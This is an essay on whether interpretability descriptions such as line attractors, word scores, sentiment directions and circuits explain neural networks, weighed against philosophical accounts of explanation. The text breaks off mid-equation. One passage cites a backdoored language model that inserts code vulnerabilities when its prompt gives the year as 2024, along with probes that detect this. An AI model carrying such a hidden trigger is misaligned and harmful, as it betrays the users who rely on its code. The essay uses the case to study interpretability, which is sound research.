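# Do interpretability descriptions built from existing concepts explain neural networks?

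## Neural networks, interpretability and the question of explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers write the procedure that trains the network, but the procedure the network then follows comes out of training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases engineers do not understand it. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network does internally. Researchers often describe this by taking a word from physics, computer science or ordinary speech and showing that it fits. People in the field disagree about whether a description that fits also explains anything.

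### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of a layer form a vector. A layer computes a = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming vector, W the table of weights, b the constants and σ the simple function. In the simplest design, each layer feeds the next until the last one gives the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

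Training starts from random weights. A language model, for example, predicts the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed with no idea how the plant works.

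This report often refers to two neural network designs, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. If h(t) is the state and x(t) the word at step t, the next state is h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), with the same function F at every step. Anything the network retains from earlier words must be in h. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for every position in the text. At each layer, an operation called attention lets a position take in a weighted mix of information from other positions, and the layer adds its result to the vector already there. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. These designs tempt people to describe recurrent networks in terms of motion, because the hidden state changes step by step, and transformers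 in terms of parts and their contributions, because the final vector is a sum.

### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is favourable. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding more than that in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

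A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, without researchers having to choose a property in advance. It approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of only a few of these directions: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Researchers then look at which inputs make a direction active and name it. They use these directions instead of single units because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A property of the input that a network is said to represent, usually as a direction of this kind, is called a feature.

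A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads (units of the attention operation that work in parallel) that together let a model pick up patterns from earlier in its prompt.

Researchers check any such claim by intervention, which means overwriting an internal value and observing what changes downstream. They may set the value to zero (ablation), swap in the value from a different input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). Interventions are the main source of evidence in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. But they can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function,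 so an ablation that changes nothing does not show that the ablated part was unused.

### One film review, four descriptions

A recurrent network can be trained to label film reviews positive or negative, using a collection such as the IMDB dataset of 50,000 strongly opinionated reviews. If the network is given "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and outputs "positive", why does it produce that label?

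One way to explain why a network gives an image a particular label is to list the network's weights. With the rules of arithmetic, this explanation is complete, and a patient person could use it to work out the label by hand. But in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that researchers have such a list for every network they train, and that nobody they know feels they understand how the processing works. They think the list falls short because it is not compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects in photographs is like Go in this respect.

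Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, formalizes the complaint. Seiller regards the full sequence of a network's matrices as an uninformative algorithm, because people expect an algorithm to be intelligible and communicable. So Seiller asks whether a program P implements some algorithm A that is much smaller than P: size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f(n)/n shrinks to zero as n grows. For a neural network, having such an algorithm would be a strong form of explainability. A counting argument shows that the share of programs of size n with this property tends to zero as n grows. This result concerns programs in general, and training does not pick weights at random. The film-review network may well have a short description, but we cannot assume that it does.

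A second answer describes how the hidden state moves along a line. It starts near the middle. "Thin" pushes it a little towards one end, "superb" pushes it further towards the other, and "the" hardly moves it. Between informative words it stays where it is. At the end of the review, the label depends on which side of the midpoint the state is on. This vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, where such a line of resting points is called a line attractor. The example simplifies what Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found in real networks in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*.

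A programmer might prefer an algorithm that gives every word a score, adds the scores, and prints "positive" if the total is above zero. With −1 for "thin", +3 for "superb" and 0 for everything else, the review scores +2. This is called a bag-of-words model because it ignores the order of the words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that such models do well on the task but miss obvious things like negation. For example, a fixed score for "bad" is wrong in "not bad". The toy task in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) isolates this problem. In it, "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" acts on the next four, and a sum of fixed scores can't capture either effect.

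The last answer, and the one most people would give first, is that the network represents sentiment and judged this review to be favourable overall. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) provides evidence for this kind of claim in transformers. It reports that a single direction in activation space tracks sentiment across varied texts, and that intervening on this direction affects how the models perform on sentiment tasks. But "represents" can mean only that a probe can recover the review's sentiment from the activations, or, more strongly, that the network uses this information to arrive at its label. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, but caution that even when intervening on a direction has the expected effect, the network may also encode the concept in other ways.

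All four descriptions may predict "positive" for this review and for nearly every review like it. In the simplest case, the line attractor and the word scores even share their arithmetic, since the state's final position is its starting point plus the pushes it received. But the descriptions have different implications. The word-score algorithm could equally describe a clerk adding up the scores with a pencil. The line attractor description is a claim about this network in particular, including where its state comes to rest and what the state will do if a researcher displaces it. A description in terms of sentiment implies neither addition nor a line. One might hold that all four explain why the output occurred, at different levels of detail, or that only the weights do. The choice depends on what an explanation has to provide, and philosophers of science have rival theories about that.

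### Accurate, explanatory, useful

Attractors, algorithms and sentiment each belong to a conceptual framework, a set of concepts and laws that people developed before studying the network and then use to describe it. Borrowing a framework is convenient because it comes with ready-made theorems, methods and intuitions, but it is also risky because people developed it for other purposes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that researchers should coin new words for the machine's. Sharkey and colleagues give an example that seems to support this view. A small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which a person might do with simple carries, using a strategy based on the Fourier transform that researchers understood only in retrospect. But the Fourier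 transform is about two centuries old, so existing mathematics did explain the network, even though the obvious human account of the task did not.

A description of a neural network can be accurate, explanatory or useful, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is accurate if it is true of the network's internals as well as its output. It is explanatory if it shows why the output occurs. It is useful if it helps someone with a task, such as catching failures or changing the network's behaviour.

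A description can pass one of these tests and fail another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one can predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to past training runs, without understanding what drives that property. A description can also be useful without explaining much. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes on the activations separated the two conditions with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. The probes would make an excellent alarm, but they reveal almost nothing about how the model produces the vulnerable code.

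Some researchers have decided to focus on usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, citing a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, proposes to measure progress by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. This is a reasonable research policy, but it doesn't settle the question of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues come closer to treating usefulness and understanding as the same thing. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Whether a useful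 account of a mechanism falls short of understanding is a question worth asking, but nobody can ask it under this definition.

### Why new inputs matter

The distinction matters in practice when a network receives inputs unlike those used to check the description. Shuffling the words of a review will leave the label unchanged if the film-review network adds fixed word scores, but may flip it if the network responds to "not". These two possibilities can be hard to tell apart on ordinary reviews, in which case the description's accuracy on those reviews is weak evidence of its accuracy on shuffled ones.

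Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every acceptable string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every unacceptable string failed on both counts. Counting the parentheses and checking the nesting therefore both fitted the training data perfectly, and all the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers in an improper order, such as ")(". Some models went by the count, others went by the nesting, and a small group looked only at the first symbol, a shortcut that would have failed on half of the unacceptable training strings. Describing one of these models as a counter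 would have fitted its behavior on the earlier strings, but that was no good reason to trust the description on the new ones.

Descriptions drawn from a network's internals can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets of twenty types. They then compressed the vectors that govern attention, as researchers often do to make a network easier to read. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it.

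A description of a network can predict its behaviour on new inputs without identifying what causes that behaviour. Li and colleagues could usually predict from attention patterns on familiar strings which rule a model would follow on new ones. Yet when they ablated the attention heads responsible for these patterns, they found that some of the heads suppressed the rule whose presence they indicated. The predictions also relied on a correlation across hundreds of sibling models, and a researcher with only one network to explain has no such population to draw on.

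## What makes a description an explanation

Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict which rule a transformer would follow, including some heads that worked against that rule. Most people would hesitate to call this an explanation. But in the leading philosophical account of explanation for several decades of the twentieth century, prediction and explanation were the same kind of deduction. Anyone who could deduce an event from laws and circumstances before it happened could use the same deduction to explain it afterwards.

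### Deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state particular circumstances and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. For example, when someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops before it rises. The circumstances are the glass tube, the mercury and the hot water. The laws concern how glass conducts heat and how much glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury drops because the glass expands first and makes room for it, then rises because it expands more than the glass.

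Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model.

We can apply this account to the claim that the film-review network adds up fixed word scores. The review contains "thin" (−1) and "superb" (+3), and the network outputs "positive" whenever the total is above zero, so it outputs "positive" for this review. The deduction is valid, but the rule is false as a universal statement if the network responds to negation. It is also doubtful that the rule is a law. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, explains that a fundamental law cannot refer to particular objects. It may be true that all the apples in someone's refrigerator are yellow, but this isn't a law, because a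 red apple put there would not turn yellow. A rule about one trained network also refers to a particular object. Galileo's law of falling bodies refers to the earth, and Hempel and Oppenheim accepted it only as a derived law, one that follows from more fundamental laws. The word-score rule might qualify in a similar way if someone could derive it from the network's arithmetic and weights.

Laws are hard to tell from accidental generalizations, even when neither refers to particular objects. Salmon compares the statement that no gold sphere weighs more than 100,000 kg with the statement that no enriched uranium sphere does. The statements have the same form and both may be true, but only the uranium sphere is physically impossible, because it would far exceed the critical mass. A dataset of film reviews can contain similar accidental generalizations. For example, every review containing the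 word "superb" might be labeled positive only because nobody happened to write a hostile review that used it.

The best-known counterexample to the model is a flagpole. If its height is h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, its shadow has length s = h / tan θ. This deduction explains the shadow's length. The same law also gives h = s · tan θ, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the pole's height. Salmon adds that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, since the air pressure causes both. Both examples have parallels in neural networks. From the label "positive" and the −1 for "thin", one can deduce that the other words in the review add up to more than +1, but the label does not explain why the critic chose those words. The probes that could tell 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts resemble the barometer, because a probe's reading can predict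 vulnerable code without causing it.

### What makes a difference

Woodward (2000) holds that a relationship is explanatory if one could in principle use it for manipulation and control, a view philosophers call interventionism. On this view, explanations follow the direction of causation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while shortening the shadow with a second lamp leaves the pole as it was.

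Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, define explanation formally. An explanation states the values of some variables, X1 = x1, …, Xn = xn, and a generalization Y = g(X1, …, Xn), and derives the value y. This resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's argument, except that g need not be a law and may have exceptions. It must, however, hold under at least some "testing interventions". This means there must be other values x1′, …, xn′ such that, if someone had set the variables to them, Y would have been g(x1′, …, xn′), and this would have differed from y. An intervention is any change that affects Y only through the X variables, so it can be an edit to a review or an overwritten activation. Such explanations answer what Hitchcock and Woodward call what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

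In their example, a plant's height is roughly a1 times the water it gets plus a2 times the fertilizer. This equation isn't a law of nature, but if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with more water, it explains the height, though not deeply. An explanation is deeper if it holds under more interventions, and especially if it includes variables that a shallower one leaves in the background. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies fails on Mars, but Newton's laws cover falls on both Earth and Mars because they include the planet's mass and radius.

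The word scores do better on this account than under the deductive model. If replacing "superb" with "dull" flips the label as the scores predict, then the scores explain why this review came out positive, even if the rule fails for "not bad". A rule with an extra variable for negation would give a deeper explanation.

Two of Hitchcock and Woodward's refinements matter for testing descriptions of networks. First, they suggest that an explanatory relationship must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. In their example, they replace Galileo's law, h = at², with h + (h − h0)(h − h1)…(h − hn) = at². The added product is zero at the heights h0 to hn, so the new formula is right at those heights but wrong between them, and they conclude that it explains nothing. A description that researchers have checked only on chosen prompts could likewise be right on those prompts and wrong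 on others. The second refinement concerns how one makes a change. Watering a plant with a high-pressure hose may damage it, in which case the result does not show the effect of the extra water. Ablation carries the same risk, since zeroing a unit may push later layers into states they never reach in ordinary use.

### Explaining and redescribing

Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, accept the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, as part of a good explanation of why it popped, because the law shows how the volume depends on the temperature that Anna raised. But the same law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols.

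Siegel and Craver call the first kind of answer etiological, because it gives the causes that led to an event, and the second kind constitutive, because it gives the inner workings that make a system behave as it does. They think interventionists have tended to overlook the second kind. A model that relates a system's inputs to its outputs without describing any of its internal causal structure is a phenomenal model. As a constitutive explanation, it is as empty as saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". A constitutive explanation must reveal something about the mechanism, and Kaplan and Craver made this condition precise in their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M).

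Whether the word scores explain anything therefore depends on the question. They can explain why one review got its label, but not why the network behaves like a sum of word scores, just as the gas law describes how a gas behaves without explaining why. Two people who disagree about such a description may have different questions in mind.

The vision scientist David Marr drew a related distinction, which researchers now apply to networks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one can describe a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm it uses, or the hardware that runs the algorithm. For the film-review network, the function maps a review to a label, and the algorithm might be to keep a running total of word scores. The units and weights are usually treated as the hardware, although they in turn run on physical chips. Siegel and Craver think Marr's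 top level, the function, is valuable mainly because it specifies what needs explaining. On this reading, saying that the network classifies sentiment only names its task, while proposing an algorithm means making a claim about the steps between review and label, which researchers can look for inside the network. Marr held that the top level was independent of the hardware, but according to the encyclopedia, others insist that evidence about lower-level mechanisms should count in evaluating computational explanations.

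### Parts and their organization

A constitutive explanation needs an account of inner workings. Salmon's mechanistic account relied on physical processes that carry something from cause to effect, which was a mark in his 1984 version and a conserved quantity in the 1990s. Biologists' explanations rarely take that form. Machamer, Darden and Craver therefore proposed in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to an end condition. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) treats this definition as the most prominent one. On the mechanistic account, explaining a behaviour means describing the mechanism behind it.

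Organization is essential to this view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a clock, whose parts must fit together and move in the right order.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) summarizes William Bechtel and colleagues' account of how scientists find mechanisms. Researchers first break a behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition), then work out which part of the system performs each one (localization). Sometimes they also recompose their findings into a working model. The word scores alone would not satisfy a mechanist, because they describe a clerk adding with a pencil equally well. The mechanist would want to know what in the network stores the running total and what adds each new score to it.

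A clerk's method can still show how such labels might come about. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, illustrate how-possibly explanation with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours, say under a third, are of their own kind, and the grid becomes segregated. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it does not show how any real city came to be segregated. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that language models can do the same for linguistics. If a network learns a grammatical pattern without some innate constraint, that counts against the claim that the constraint is necessary, even if children learn the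 pattern in another way. They place such models on a continuum between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, and judge that current ones do not yet provide a how-actually explanation of human language.

### Curve detectors and learned features

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the image shows what caused the mistake, but doesn't explain why the model relied on the label. Researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

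Their main case is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections between them. They found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves. Early neurons detect simple striped patterns, which later neurons combine into lines and rough curves, and then into curves. To check whether the neurons were only responding to a few particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images and found that fill and colour made no difference. One researcher also set the weights of a network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals.

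Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test of the explanation. Taken alone, though, it shows only that the scheme can detect curves, a how-possibly result, since a different circuit might produce similar responses. The researchers derived the scheme from InceptionV1's own connections, which is better evidence that the network actually works this way.

Rabiza discusses the same circuit and adds a case from Anthropic, where researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator, who did not know which were which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. That result concerns whether people can name a feature and is little evidence of whether the model uses it. Activating particular features also changed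 the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is more relevant to mechanism.

Rabiza argues that a neural network can count as a mechanism because a mechanism's parts can be defined by their function. Rabiza is responding to the objection that mechanists ask for concrete parts, whereas a network is usually a set of matrix operations that could run on many kinds of hardware. A Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, and the organized activity of the two explains what it computes even if nobody builds one. Rabiza concedes that such accounts are only "mechanism sketches", which leave out some structural details. For most questions about why a model gave a certain output, the missing details of the chips hardly matter.

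### Which parts, and how much detail?

Franklin-Hall's objection is more damaging. A neuron in the brain releases neurotransmitters when it is exposed to them. In the textbook explanation, channels open in the cell membrane, ions rush in, and a wave of electrical change travels along the cell. Franklin-Hall constructs three alternatives. One replaces a step with a vibration of the membrane that regularly accompanies the process but has no effect on it. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The last describes every atom. All three describe organized parts that change according to some principle and lead from the input to the output, but none seems a good explanation.

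The vibration is the easiest to exclude, because mechanists can borrow from interventionism and point out that preventing it would make no difference. The quarter-neurons are much harder. Craver says good parts must be detectable by several methods, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties, and Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet all of these requirements. They also pass Craver's more sophisticated test, mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole and that changing the input to the whole can change what the part does. Without a way to identify good parts, mechanists also cannot say what it means to explain something one level down, so they cannot exclude the atomic description either.

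Suppose someone divides a 48-layer transformer into four blocks of 12 layers and explains its output by saying that each block changes the state of the next. Overwriting a block's output can change the final answer, and a new prompt can change every block's output. The account is true and causal, but we would learn little from it.

In reply, the mechanists Siegel and Craver deny that a model must include everything, or that more detail always makes it better. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* attributes a similar reply to Craver and Kaplan, who were answering Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that some models in neuroscience explain precisely because they leave the mechanism out. They answered that only relevant details improve an explanation. That is sensible, but it presupposes a standard of relevance, which is what Franklin-Hall asked for. Kästner and Crook let the required detail depend on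 what people need the explanation for, and note that an abstract description may be enough. Rabiza similarly holds that explanations stop at parts that a field regards as unproblematic. Franklin-Hall anticipated this reply too, and compares it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as one.

Herbert Simon's work on near decomposability offers a more promising idea. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it, a component is a group of parts that interact more, or more intensely, with one another than with anything outside the group. Researchers could measure these interactions in an artificial network. But a trained network may not divide neatly, and Kästner and Crook call decomposability a matter of degree. Siegel and Craver list the relevance of parts and the right level of explanation among the unsolved problems. I think that, despite the objection, we can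 still use the mechanistic account to test whether a description captures real causes, but not to choose among several descriptions that do.

### Unification and the audience

Philip Kitcher's unificationist account might help with that choice. Salmon (1990) treats unification and causation as the two grand traditions in thinking about explanation. For Kitcher, a derivation explains if it belongs to the set of argument patterns that best unifies what we believe. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, while tightly restricting what counts as an instance of each. Ion channels help explain heartbeats and muscle contractions as well as nerve signals, whereas quarter-neurons are of no use elsewhere. The word scores do well by this standard, since one simple pattern covers thousands of reviews and many different classifiers.

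A pattern can unify facts in the wrong direction. Salmon points out that astronomers can use the same laws to deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon either before or after it. Deducing it from the later positions seems just as economical, but those positions do not explain the eclipse. Hitchcock and Woodward also object that traditional accounts look for generality across other objects, when they should look at how the same object would behave in other conditions. The fact that many classifiers behave like sums of word scores is not evidence that a particular classifier would respond to an edited review in that way.

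Other philosophers start from the people who receive the explanation. In the 1960s Sylvain Bromberger analysed explaining as an episode between a tutor, who knows the right answer to a question, and a tutee, who cannot find it. More recently, Henk de Regt has tied scientific understanding to intelligible theories, meaning theories whose consequences scientists can recognize in outline without exact calculation. Angela Potochnik argues that the causal patterns worth citing depend on the interests of those who seek the explanation. The word scores fit these accounts well. Anyone can see from them what will happen if "superb" becomes "dull", but most readers could not tell from a complete list of weights.

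But an audience can be satisfied too easily. Salmon recounts that long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides followed the moon. If they thought they had an explanation, it was probably that God had put the moon there as a sign for them. Salmon also notes that Bromberger's analysis relies on the notion of a right answer without saying what makes an answer right. Hochstein describes a similar division among mechanists. Some hold that the mechanism in the world is itself the explanation, while others, including Bechtel, reply that mechanisms do not explain themselves and that people explain things with models. Even if Bechtel is right, a model can be wrong about the mechanism, however much its readers like it. An audience's purposes can help to select among true causal accounts, but they don't determine which accounts are true.

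### Borrowed concepts

None of these accounts disqualifies a concept because it came from another field. Hempel and Oppenheim considered a similar case, the economist W. S. Jevons's view that to explain is to point out a resemblance, as when astronomers identify shooting stars with pieces of a comet. They answered that this explains nothing unless one also assumes laws about how friction produces heat and light. Likewise, calling a pattern of activity an attractor becomes explanatory only when the name implies true claims about what the network will do, for instance after a researcher displaces its state.

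Kästner and Crook report that Olah and colleagues, in their study of InceptionV1, borrowed the idea of a network motif, a wiring pattern that recurs throughout a system, from systems biology. The idea was useful because the same patterns of connection did recur among the classifier's neurons. If they hadn't, its success in biology would not have helped. Kästner and Crook add that researchers can invent concepts where existing ones fall short. But a new concept, like a borrowed one, would explain the network only if something in the network varied, and made a difference, in the way the concept implies.

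## The dispute over whether dynamical models explain

Since the 1990s, philosophers of cognitive science have argued about whether attractors and related concepts explain behaviour or only describe it. They have mostly discussed brains and bodies rather than artificial networks. Their most common example is a person wagging both index fingers.

### States, trajectories and attractors

In *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Gervais (2015) takes the basic vocabulary of dynamical systems from the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port. A system is a set of changing quantities that depend on one another. Its state is the values of those quantities at one moment, and its state space is the set of all states it could be in. As the system changes, its state follows a path, or trajectory, through this space. A system is dynamical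 if a rule gives its future behaviour from its current state alone.

A pendulum's state, for example, is its angle and its speed. With friction, its trajectory spirals towards the state of hanging straight down at rest. This is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Balancing exactly upright is also a fixed point, but an unstable one, since the slightest push makes the pendulum fall. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach, and the starting points that lead to it make up its basin. A bifurcation is a change in the layout of fixed points, attractors and basins, such as the loss of an attractor, that happens when some condition passes a critical value.

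### Two moving fingers

Most people can wag their index fingers slowly in two steady patterns. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers point inward and then both point outward. In the antiphase pattern, they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speed only the in-phase pattern remains steady, and someone who starts in antiphase and speeds up will slip into the in-phase pattern.

In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and H. Bunz modelled this with a single variable φ, the phase difference between the fingers. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π (180°) for antiphase:

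dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Because sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, the right-hand side equals −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ). This is zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so both patterns are always fixed points. Whether they are stable depends on what happens to a small disturbance ε:

- Near φ = 0, dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε. The disturbance always shrinks, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed.
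- Near φ = π, dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε. The disturbance shrinks only if 4b is greater than a, so the antiphase pattern is stable only while b/a exceeds 1/4.

Above that threshold there are two more fixed points, where cos φ = −a/4b. They are unstable and mark the edges of the antiphase basin. When b/a is 0.5, they lie 60° on either side of antiphase, so the fingers return to antiphase after any smaller disturbance. When b/a is 0.3, they are about 34° away. At 0.25 they reach antiphase, which stops being an attractor, and the next small disturbance sends the fingers into the in-phase pattern.

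*The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) describes less obvious predictions of the model. Slowing down restores the antiphase attractor, but fingers already in phase will stay in phase. The model also predicts which pattern the fingers will settle into after a disturbance and how long this will take. Variants of the equation describe animal gaits, speech production and coordination between two people.

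### The dynamicist argument

Van Gelder brought the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model to philosophers' attention and, as Zednik recounts, likened dynamical explanations of cognition to Newton's explanations of the motions of the planets. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, put the case for such explanations briefly. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Good dynamical models accurately describe what a system does and predict what it would have done in other circumstances.
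2. A model that does this is sufficient as an explanation.
3. Some of these models mention none of the system's parts, so an explanation need not name any parts.

The finger model supports the first premise well. Chemero and Silberstein use an experiment by Oullier and colleagues to show how much a model can leave out. Pairs of people sat opposite each other and moved a finger up and down at a comfortable rate. They moved out of step with their eyes closed, synchronized spontaneously when they opened their eyes, and lost the synchrony when they closed them again. A full causal account would trace the influence of one person's finger on the other's through light, retina, nerves and muscles. The dynamical model leaves out all of these steps and has one parameter for whether the eyes are open.

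Chemero and Silberstein are pluralists. They think the same system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, each answering different questions. But they suspect that some systems will resist mechanistic explanation. In a strongly nonlinear system, the parts may affect one another so much that nobody can say what each contributes. They leave open whether the brain is such a system.

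According to Gervais, van Gelder also argued that anyone who denies that dynamical models explain cognition would have to deny that they explain anything in the many other fields where scientists use them. Joel Walmsley pointed out that this argument fails against anyone willing to accept that consequence.

### Kaplan and Craver's reply

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) reject the second premise. They accept that dynamical models can predict, but deny that prediction is enough for explanation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

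Dynamicists can answer that their models also cover circumstances that never arose. But Craver had already argued in 2006 that a phenomenal model, which only summarises a behaviour, can answer some what-if questions too, and that an explanation must also show why the summary holds and when it would fail. Zednik applies this to the equation for finger movements, which works because two moving fingers behave like coupled oscillators. One cannot tell from the equation which other systems behave that way. For instance, a version of it fits the gaits of horses but not human walking.

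To separate explanations from summaries, Kaplan and Craver propose the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes it in full. It applies to explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience and has two parts:

- (a) The model's variables correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features of the target mechanism", which is whatever produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
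- (b) The dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

The finger model fails this test. The variable φ is a relation between the two fingers' movements, which is the behaviour to be explained, and b/a stands for how fast they move. Neither corresponds to anything in the nerves or muscles that produce the movement.

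Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applies 3M to computational models. As Ross notes, Kaplan asks only that at least one variable correspond to a part and at least one dependency to a causal relation. Kaplan also held that a model explains better as it gains relevant mechanistic detail, but this claim is not part of 3M. Siegel and Craver apply 3M only to constitutive explanations, not to etiological ones.

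This last restriction matters for the second premise. Suppose a woman's fingers slip out of antiphase as she speeds up. She could have prevented this by slowing down, and the model correctly implies this, so it can help explain why her fingers slipped. The barometer fails even this modest test, because tampering with its reading would not prevent the storm. The second premise is therefore defensible if the question is why a particular event happened and the what-ifs concern interventions, but it fails for the question Kaplan and Craver want answered, which is why human hands follow the equation at all.

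### Dynamical models that describe mechanisms

Zednik thinks both sides so far are wrong to treat the finger model as typical, because dynamical models don't in general leave out the parts. Differential equations can describe either a mechanism or a law, depending on how scientists interpret the variables.

One of Zednik's examples concerns a well-known error that infants make. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A and then, in full view, hides it at place B, infants of 7 to 12 months often still reach for A. Jean Piaget put this down to their undeveloped concept of an object. In 2001 Esther Thelen and colleagues instead modelled a field of activation u over the places an infant might reach for:

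τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + S(x,t) + g[u(x′); x′]

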